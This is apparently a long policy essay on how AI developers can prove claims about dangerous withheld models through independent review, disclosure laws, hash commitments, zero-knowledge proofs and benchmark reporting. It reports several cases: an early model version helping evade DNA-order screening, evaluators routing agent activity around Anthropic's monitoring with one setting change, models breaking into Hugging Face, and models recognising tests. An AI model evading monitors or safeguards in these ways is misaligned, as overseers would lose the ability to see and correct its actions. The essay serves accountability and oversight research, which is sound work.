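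The team tested several versions of the same model. One had the full safeguards that customers would get. Another lacked the separate classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, which showed whether the model itself would refuse. A third had no biological safeguards, which showed what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

On a difficult virology test, the version of the new model without classifiers scored about 61 percent, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. Its score was only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and the new model did worse on some other tests. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability.

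The low refusal rate was more worrying. One test measures whether a model will help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. It sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user methods that work on dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start.

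SecureBio published the failure rate, the dates and the outcome of the fix without explaining how to evade screening. It also disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but said it had kept control of its own methods.

#### The cryptographers and the lattice papers

When Anthropic published its results on lattice cryptography in November 2026, most people who depended on encryption couldn't read the mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the results for them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the new attack didn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of the American standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods.

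In this case the papers were also published in full, so any other cryptographer could check the panel's summary against them. The public had no such assessment of the secret discoveries that led to official warnings days later. Soghoian's proposal to brief outside cryptographers and let them discuss what they learned would have come closer to providing one. Those cryptographers could have confirmed which systems were in danger, and how soon, without describing the attack.

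### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws on advanced AI combine public summaries with fuller reports to officials. They are much stricter about models a company releases than about models it withholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. When they deploy a new model covered by the law, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators took part.

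A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. Anthropic's safety framework lacked similar labelling when it reserved the right to exclude "sensitive" details.

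Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty can cover a model that the company never releases, but the summaries are not public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

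Whether a withheld model needs a public report depends on what "deploy" means. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to protect their own software, so a limited release like that probably counts as deployment, provided the model is large enough for the law to cover. OpenAI never gave GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, so it had no duty to publish a deployment report.

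The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including when they withhold a model. A lab that invented such a danger for publicity could therefore break the law, though officials would need the lab's private evidence to prove it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law on what developers must publish and may redact, and it also ties the public report on a model to the model's deployment. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Faster reporting helps officials more than the public, which will still depend on what companies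 publish.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires the most outside review. Charnock and colleagues note that large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits begin in 2028.

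The audit duty applies to the developer every year, whether or not it releases a model. But an auditor who checks compliance may establish only that the developer followed its own process when it withheld a model, and a developer could follow that process fully and still exaggerate the model's abilities.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework, and a detailed report on each model before it goes on the European market. They publish summaries of these documents when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove text that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Unlike California's law, the code does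 not require them to explain each removal.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the models, with some exceptions. It calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, doesn't specify what this means in practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

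These duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. A limited release to European partners may well count as putting the model on the market. A model that never leaves the company probably falls outside the main duties unless it supports a service the company sells.

The law would thus have produced the least public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model for which the public already had the least. Lawmakers had sensible reasons to focus on models that people can use. But a model that staff use inside a company can also cause harm, and a short independent summary would take little work compared with a full system card.

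### How a lab can weaken a review

A lab that chooses its own reviewer can choose a friendly one, and even Illinois lets the developer hire the reviewer. An evaluator that needs the next contract also has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

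But even an unpaid evaluator like METR can't do this work unless labs invite it in, and a lab could punish a harsh report by not renewing the invitation. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take jobs at a lab they have assessed. Rotation is difficult because each new team must learn how the company's systems work, and few people have the expertise. Requiring every lab to host evaluators would address the problem more directly, because a lab could no longer keep them all out.

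Labs that decide when to invite reviewers can choose moments that make them look good. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments partly for this reason. They also see value in reviews that follow an agreed trigger, such as a serious incident. A decision to withhold a finished model would be an obvious trigger to add.

The lab may also influence the wording. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR (2026) accepted the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2. METR disclosed this at the top of both summaries and could have refused to approve a misleading version. But readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, so these summaries deserve less weight than a report the evaluator fully controls.

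Even an honest review can be nearly worthless if the reviewers have too little time. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

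A lab preparing to release a model can argue that every extra week of testing delays its customers, but that argument doesn't apply once the lab has decided to withhold the model. It can then give an evaluator a month, and readers should ask why if it still offers only three days.

### Mistakes that reviewers share with the lab

An independent evaluator can still repeat the lab's mistakes. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's tests had failed to reveal an ability, METR could easily have missed it too.

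Evaluators and labs also use many of the same methods, and a model that recognises one group's tests may recognise the other's. In that case, a second favourable review adds little evidence to the first. In the illustrative calculation, a reviewer had a 10 percent chance of endorsing a false claim. If two reviewers err independently, the chance that both endorse it is 1 percent, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is still 10 percent.

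Deep access helps evaluators find things the lab has missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring covered only activity that the system labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around it. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. METR thought some of the flaws would have been hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

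Reviewers need more than access, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed in remarks carried by EconoTimes that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Reviewers of a model withheld for its hacking skills must know how real attacks work, and reviewers of one withheld because it deceives people must know how to tell a lie from a mistake.

### Trusting the reviewer

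Reviewers who hold a lab's secrets become targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believed the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. This risk is lower when evaluators work on the lab's premises and computers, because less material has to leave the lab.

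The arrangement also requires the public to trust an evaluator instead of the lab. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists must generally trust an evaluator not to lie. But she doesn't want them to have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, so she thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the lab.

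Her objection is especially strong for claims about losing control of AI, because scientists have no settled way to measure that risk. An evaluator who declares a model too deceptive to release is making a much less standard judgement than a bank examiner, who applies accounting rules that others have tested for decades. A one-paragraph verdict leaves out the reasoning that other scientists most need to see.

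Even Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness. She acknowledges that evaluators must work around redactions that protect intellectual property, and METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. If the best evidence is a working attack on unpatched software, outsiders will have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty, at least until the maintainers fix the flaw.

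## The case for proving a claim without publishing its details

An independent reviewer can report a verdict, but the public still has to trust the reviewer. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with a calculation that anyone can run. With a hash commitment, a publisher can keep a document secret now, and people can check that it hasn't changed when it is released. A zero-knowledge proof lets people check a claim immediately without ever seeing the secret evidence behind it.

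If these methods worked perfectly, a lab could give sceptics evidence it couldn't have faked, without revealing anything attackers could copy or inviting anyone into its offices. But each method proves only one precisely worded statement, which is always narrower than "this model is too dangerous to release".

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file. To commit to a document m, a publisher picks a long random number r and publishes

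c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. Later the publisher releases m and r, and anyone can run H on them and see whether the result is c.

The publisher can't swap in a different document afterwards, because that would take two documents with the same code. For a 224-bit code, the length Anthropic used in April, the best general method for finding such a pair needs about 2^112 attempts. A computer trying a billion billion documents a second would take more than 100 million years.

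The random number r protects documents that people could guess. Suppose a lab commits to a test score, such as "73.0 percent", without using r. Only 1,001 scores are possible with one decimal place, so a reader can hash them all and find the match. If the lab adds a 256-bit random number, the reader would have to guess that as well. A long document needs less protection, since nobody is likely to guess a ten-page report word for word.

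Scientists used a cruder version of this method centuries ago. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the scrambled letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they spelled, which showed that he had known the law in 1676.

### The fifteen codes in the Mythos Preview post

In April, Carlini and colleagues published fifteen codes, each standing for a document they couldn't yet release. The documents included two browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and reports on three flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each code with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

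They also admitted in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". A code proves only that the publisher had a particular file by a particular date. The file may describe a trivial flaw, or one that an employee found without the model's help. The publisher may also have hashed a hundred other files that turned out to be worthless. A lab with nothing to show could produce fifteen codes in a minute, so the codes alone shouldn't make anyone more confident in the claim.

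The codes become useful once the lab has to open them. In the earlier calculation, a bare announcement left an outsider with a 0.44 probability that a lab's claim was true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab with a true claim opens its codes on time and satisfies experts 90 percent of the time, while a lab with a false claim does so 10 percent of the time. The probability stays at 0.44 when the lab publishes the codes. It rises to about 0.87 if the lab later opens them on time and satisfies experts, and falls to about 0.08 if it doesn't.

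On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen as codes. The promised limit for anything Anthropic had reported by launch day was 20 August. Some of the flaws seem to have become public by other routes. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one code covered a certificate flaw made public the morning the post appeared. This was probably a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that let an attacker impersonate any website. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) gives its publication date as 7 April. Anthropic has also listed a flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that closely resembles the unnamed one in the April post.

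A reader still can't match these flaws to the codes, because doing so requires the exact file that Anthropic hashed. Once a flaw is public and patched, Anthropic has little security reason to keep its report private. The delay mattered less than it might have, because outside firms had confirmed more than 1,500 of the model's findings by late May, and people no longer needed the fifteen codes to believe that it could find real flaws.

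### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Since 22 May Anthropic has run a much larger system of commitments, a public ledger that held 7,349 codes by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a code. Each code is a hash of a document in a fixed format that names the project, describes the flaw, and lists the severity ratings so far and the hash of any file that demonstrates the flaw. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, readers see only the code and a date. They can download the document when the disclosure period ends.

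This improves on the April codes in two ways. Anthropic never removes a code, so it can't quietly drop a claim that turned out badly. It also fixes the severity ratings in advance, so it can't lower them to make the model look better calibrated.

Anthropic was slow at first to reveal the findings in the ledger. In June, Garrity counted 27 findings that had been fixed and revealed, and ten that were still unrevealed after the 90 days set in Anthropic's disclosure policy (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Another 168 were due to reach 90 days within a month. According to Garrity, Anthropic didn't update the ledger again until late August.

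The opened entries vary in quality. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026) works much as intended. It describes a memory flaw in Unicorn, a program that imitates computer processors. The hashed document identifies the faulty register values and what they do, so readers can check that Anthropic didn't improve its description after seeing the fix. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed the flaw, though the document includes no working demonstration.

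By contrast, the hashed document behind Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) is almost blank. It has the title "nsfd one", lists the project as Linux and the severity as high, and has no description. The published report describes a serious flaw in Linux's file-sharing code that an attacker could exploit without logging in, but Anthropic could have attached a report on almost any serious Linux flaw to the same hash. The flaw is real, but the evidence for it is the public record of the Linux fix.

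#### When the commitment was made

A commitment also needs a date that outsiders can trust. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that it can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) lists a commitment date of 28 March, but the hashed document contains a timestamp from 14 May. Anthropic must have computed the hash at least six weeks after the listed date, when the flaw had been public for over a month.

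This looks like careless record-keeping, since Anthropic published both the timestamp and the warning. But it means a ledger code proves possession only from the day outsiders could first see it. A lab can establish that date by sending its codes somewhere it doesn't control. The day after the ledger opened, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle quoted Anthropic's totals on a public security mailing list, which keeps its own dated archive. A similar message containing the codes would have proved that Anthropic had them by the date it was sent.

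#### Letting outsiders choose what to open

If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the code and the date. Editing a document also retires its old code and creates a new one, so readers can't tell whether a withdrawal was a false alarm or a harmless correction. They can still count the withdrawals, which they couldn't do if a lab hashed a thousand doubtful reports and mentioned only the best fifteen.

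A lab could deal with selective opening more thoroughly by letting someone else choose which files it opens. The standard cryptographic method for this is the hash tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. The lab hashes each file to produce a code, then keeps hashing the codes in pairs until one remains. That code commits the lab to every file. To open one file out of a thousand, the lab releases the file and about ten intermediate codes.

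OpenAI could have used this method when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose it had published a misconduct rate and one code covering a thousand test transcripts, then let an outsider pick 50 at random and read them confidentially. If OpenAI had misdescribed a tenth of the transcripts, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent. The other 950 transcripts would stay private. OpenAI could still have left bad transcripts out of the set covered by the code, so a reviewer would need to see the test logs to rule that out.

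### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A commitment makes people wait for the evidence, and some evidence may never be safe to release. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim while keeping the supporting evidence secret.

The prover makes a public claim, called the statement, such as "there is an input that crashes this program". The witness is the secret that makes the statement true, in this case the input itself. A good proof system needs three properties:

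- **Completeness.** A prover who has a valid witness can convince an honest verifier.
- **Soundness.** A prover can't convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a tiny probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness.

In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to them. The prover wants to show that the balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of answering correctly in 20 straight rounds would be less than one in a million. The verifier becomes almost certain that the balls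 differ in colour but never learns which is red.

The verifier also couldn't convince anyone else with a recording of the game, because the two of them could have agreed on the answers beforehand. For a public claim, the prover needs something that strangers can check. Modern systems generate the verifier's challenges with a hash function, so the prover can't choose them. They then produce a short file that anyone can verify. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine does this for ordinary programs. It proves that a particular public program, given some secret input, produced a particular output.

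### Google's secret quantum circuits

Google used such a system in March 2026 for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which also protects most cryptocurrencies. Breaking this cryptography with Shor's algorithm requires a large, reliable quantum computer, and Google had found ways to run the algorithm on a smaller one.

Symbolic Software (2026) describes the two quantum circuits for attacking a common 256-bit curve. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum information built from many error-prone physical ones, and a Toffoli gate is a basic operation that takes many resources to carry out reliably. Google projected that either attack would take minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, which would still be far larger than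 any that existed.

Google published these totals but kept the circuits secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that Google wanted to let people verify the threat without giving bad actors instructions for an attack, and that it had consulted the US government. Cryptocurrency owners would learn that they should move to safer encryption, and experts could check that Google hadn't invented the numbers.

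#### What the proofs covered

The proofs covered one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. According to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, one circuit used 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million resource-intensive gates for this step, and the other used 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million of those gates. Shor's algorithm repeats the step many times, and with either circuit the whole attack takes about 33 times as many of these gates as one addition. Readers had to check this estimate for the whole attack themselves.

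Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Google's proof worked. Google wrote a Rust program that simulated a circuit, tested whether it added points correctly and counted the resources it used. Google then ran this program on its secret circuit inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The proof established that Google had some input for which the program reported a correct addition within the published resource limits.

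#### The forgery

Proving that the program reported a good circuit is slightly different from proving that Google had one. If the program had a bug, someone might find an input that made it report a correct addition using impossibly few computing resources. Trail of Bits, which specialises in software security, pointed out that this turned a quantum computing problem into an ordinary software security problem.

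By 17 April Trail of Bits had found memory and logic errors in Google's code and used them to forge a proof with better figures than Google's. thenote.app's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a summary of the firm's post, lists the forged figures as 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the forgery, and nobody could have distinguished it from a genuine proof by examining the file. Google has since fixed the errors.

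An expert would have rejected those figures, because adding points involves multiplication, which a circuit can't do without Toffoli gates or something equivalent. But someone trying to deceive would have chosen believable numbers. The cryptography worked properly, since Trail of Bits did have an input for which the program reported those results. The fault was in the program, which was meant to translate "a good circuit" into something a computer could check.

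The forgery showed that anyone relying on the original proof was also trusting that Google had written a bug-free simulator and that nobody at Google had exploited a bug in it. It didn't show that Google's claim was false. Trail of Bits could find the errors because Google had published the code. A lab that kept its checking program secret would be asking for much more trust, however strong the cryptography.

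#### The reproduction

The proof became less important when other researchers matched and then beat Google's circuits in about two months. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported this on 2 June. The result confirmed that Google's numbers were achievable, which the flawed proof could no longer do by itself.

The two-month delay from secrecy also gave defenders hardly any extra time, because replacing encryption takes years. Google's published totals may even have helped the researchers, who knew from them that circuits of that size existed and could tell when they had caught up. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the method secret, but it shows more convincingly than an ordinary announcement that a method exists.

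#### The weaknesses found by AI labs

The same difficulty affects the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. If either lab had a practical attack, it could prove this by taking a public key that nobody has the private key for, such as one derived from the digits of pi, and publishing the private key. Readers would learn that the lab could break that kind of encryption, but not how.

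An attack that is still too slow to run needs a different kind of proof. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) describes a system that lets someone show they have a valid proof of a theorem, written in the proof-checking language Lean, without revealing the proof. In tests it handled 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library within four and a half minutes each, but only 14.1 percent of those in its main mathematics library. A lab might use something similar to prove that a faster attack exists.

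In either case the statement would have to name the encryption method, which officials had declined to do. A hash commitment wouldn't have to name it. If each lab had sent a hash of its findings to an outside archive before learning of the other's work, the public could eventually check that the two discoveries were separate.

### What a lab could prove about a model

#### That it has found a software flaw

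Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a tool, *Cheesecloth*, for proving that someone knows a flaw in a program. The statement being proved is that some input makes the program misbehave in a defined way, such as writing to memory it shouldn't touch, and the witness is that input. They produced proofs for flaws in old versions of real software, including Heartbleed in the encryption library OpenSSL and a memory flaw in FFmpeg.

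A zero-knowledge proof that an exploit works is much stronger evidence than a hash, because a lab without a working input can't produce one. It would have suited the Mythos Preview announcement, where most of the flaws were unpatched. But the verifier has to know which program the proof is about, so attackers learn which program to examine. Cheesecloth, a system for producing these proofs, also reveals some information about which parts of the program run, in order to keep the proofs manageable. Those details might be enough for an attacker who already has a capable model to find the flaw.

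A proof of this kind also doesn't show who found the flaw, because a human expert with the same input could produce the same proof. To connect the flaw to the model, a lab would have to prove that the model generated the input, which takes far more computation.

#### That it achieved a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a test result for a secret model. The lab commits to the model's weights, runs the model on a public test, and proves that the committed weights produced the answers behind the score. Readers can then be sure that the lab didn't make up the score or use a different model for the hard questions.

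Readers can't be sure that the model's score reflects its capability, because the lab may have trained it on the test questions before committing to the weights. To rule this out, someone outside the lab should write or select the questions after the lab publishes its commitment. If the lab later released the model, an evaluator with access to the weights could also use the commitment to check that it was the model the lab had withheld.

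Proofs suit claims of dangerous ability better than claims of safety. A lab needs only one set of prompts that succeeds to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, the lab would have to rule out every prompt and tool that anyone might try. A proof about one test run can't do that, since a low score could mean that the lab hadn't tried very hard to get the model to succeed.

#### That it knows the answers to a secret test

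People who test whether a model can answer questions about making weapons can't safely publish the correct answers. Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) suggests publishing the questions with hashes of the answers. A lab can hash its model's answer and compare the result with the published hash, while someone who doesn't know the answer learns little from it.

The method's weakness is that an attacker can guess the answers. If an answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, one computer could try them all in under three hours, even with a hash function deliberately slowed to one second per attempt. Adding a secret random number would prevent this, but it would also stop the lab from checking its answers. Bricman recognised the danger that a more capable model can help an attacker shorten the list of candidates. The method also needs answers with exactly one correct spelling, so it can test whether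 a model knows a fact but not whether the model can guide someone through a difficult experiment.

Hashmarks don't prove a score to the public either. A lab could claim to have matched 90 percent of the codes, and nobody could check without seeing the answers. The lab would need to combine hashmarks with a zero-knowledge proof or show the answers to a reviewer.

#### That particular hardware ran the test

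Some processors have a sealed area designed so that the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If a lab runs a test this way, outsiders can check the signature and learn which model and test program produced the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype, built for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, that keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the lab.

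Hardware attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor does little more than its normal work. But the public has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine instead of a mathematical proof. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack could also undermine the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

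The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company's customers don't normally have. A lab testing its own model in its own data centre does have that access, and may have a reason to cheat. The test would be better run on a machine that the lab and the evaluator guard together, or one owned by a third party that neither controls.

### The cost of proving what a large model did

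A zero-knowledge proof of a large model's answer takes far longer to produce than the answer itself. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) generated a proof for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over a 2,048-token text in under 15 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The same chip could run the model on that text in well under a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long as the calculation it covered.

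Anthropic's search of OpenBSD allows a rough estimate of the cost for a withheld model. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. If proving a run costs a thousand times as much as the run itself, a proof of that run would cost about $50,000, and a proof of all thousand runs in the search would cost about $20 million. These figures are rough because labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, larger models need many chips working together, and newer proof systems may be faster. A complete proof would also have to cover the debuggers and other programs that the model ran during the search.

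A lab could feasibly prove the successful run, but readers would learn nothing about the failures. It could instead commit to all the runs, let an outsider pick a random sample, and prove those. For most claims about hacking, proving that the flaw exists would be more sensible, because the computation required would depend on the program containing the flaw and not on the size of the model.

### A proved score and a proved danger

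Proving that a score is correct wouldn't settle what it means. Critics of AISI's hacking tests of Mythos Preview objected that the targets had almost no defences, and few claimed the scores were wrong. A cryptographic proof also can't replace an experiment that measures uplift.

Withholding a test's details can also hide reasons to doubt the score. Critics could discount Mythos Preview's high success rate in the Firefox test because Anthropic had disclosed how heavily that rate depended on two bugs. If Anthropic had published only a zero-knowledge proof of the rate, readers would have been certain of the number but badly misled about what it meant. A lab that uses such a proof should therefore also describe the test in full, including how many different flaws the model exploited and which defences the testers had switched off.

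## Whether convincing evidence can be separated from instructions for misuse

People who hold the four views on publication disagree about three questions: whether a lab can prove its claim without teaching anyone to do harm, whether withholding details achieves much, and whether a claim deserves trust when some of its data are missing. A lab can usually publish convincing evidence without instructions for misuse, so it usually doesn't have to choose between credibility and safety. It shows how capable or unreliable a model is mainly through counts, comparisons and a description of the test, which seldom help anyone carry out an attack. Attackers want the model's successful answers, which most readers don't need. Evidence and instructions are hardest to separate when the claim concerns a particular target, because the method for breaking into an unpatched program is both the evidence and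 the attack.

### What a full test report contains

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things a lab should report about a test of whether its model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They designed the list for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No single test needs all 28 items because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking.

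| What the lab reports | What it helps prove | What it could teach a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| The threat, and the ability the test measures | That the test bears on a real danger | Which steps are hardest, if the account is precise |
| Which scores would show the ability present or absent, and when the lab chose them | That the lab didn't move the goalposts | Nothing |
| An example question and answer | How hard and how realistic the test is | A working method, if the lab removes nothing |
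| Number and format of questions, and how experts made and checked the answer key (3 items) | That the score reflects knowledge, not guesswork or bad marking | Almost nothing, without the key itself |
| Who or what marked the answers, how, and how well markers agreed (6 items) | That other markers would give a similar score | Almost nothing |
| The model version and its active safeguards (2 items) | That the score applies to the model in question | Little |
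| Elicitation techniques | That testers got the most out of the model | How to get more out of a similar one |
| Typical and best scores, uncertainty and number of runs (2 items) | That the result wasn't luck | Nothing |
| Results under other conditions, such as with extra tools | What the ability depends on | Which tools are worth adding |
| Human scores or another comparison (5 items) | That the model adds to what people can already do | Almost nothing |
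| The lab's conclusion, what would refute it, forecasts, time for review and internal disagreements (5 items) | That the conclusion follows from the results | Little, though rivals may learn how fast the lab expects to progress |

Only four of the 28 items could teach a misuser much: the threat description, the example question, the elicitation techniques and the results under other conditions. By publishing the other 24 in full, a lab could give readers most of what they need to judge the score.

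McCaslin and colleagues let a lab black out most of the example question it publishes. Their own example asks how to enhance an unnamed trait of an unnamed pathogen, and the answer replaces four steps of the procedure with a label giving their length, about 600 words. Readers learn that the model had to write a long procedure rather than choose from a list, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. They can't tell whether the answer was right, so they have to rely on the markers' qualifications, whether the markers knew which answers came from a model, and how often the markers agreed with each other. A lab can safely publish all of this information about the marking.

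Elicitation details are harder to publish, but a lab can omit them without losing marks if it confirms that it gave them to an independent body, such as AISI, and that body provides a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that would justify an omission, including how to obtain weapons, how to complete critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. They also didn't want to make labs reveal proprietary methods, so an omission may protect a trade secret rather than prevent misuse.

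STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not the quality of the test, so a lab could earn full marks for describing a poor test well. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release also needs evidence that the model has expert laboratory skills, and a multiple-choice benchmark provides little. In one example, a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks these skills, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work.

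The lab also has to show that its safeguards aren't good enough. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* for reporting results both with and without safeguards. They found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Publishing compliance rates could help misusers choose among released models, but it wouldn't help them misuse a withheld model, because they don't have access to it.

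### Hacking

A successful answer to a hacking test may be a working exploit that attackers could use. Researchers who build public benchmarks work around this by using flaws that maintainers have already patched. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats the harder checks with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that worked once.

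Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other model reached that level on any of them with the same setup. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts. ExploitGym, built by researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions, is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

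These results are better evidence than April's Firefox test, which Anthropic had designed for itself. Anyone can try the same problems on another model, and readers don't learn of any unfixed flaw. But a model's training data may have included discussion of an old flaw. Cheng and colleagues also ran a third test, SCONE-bench, using 12 attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. The attacks targeted smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model.

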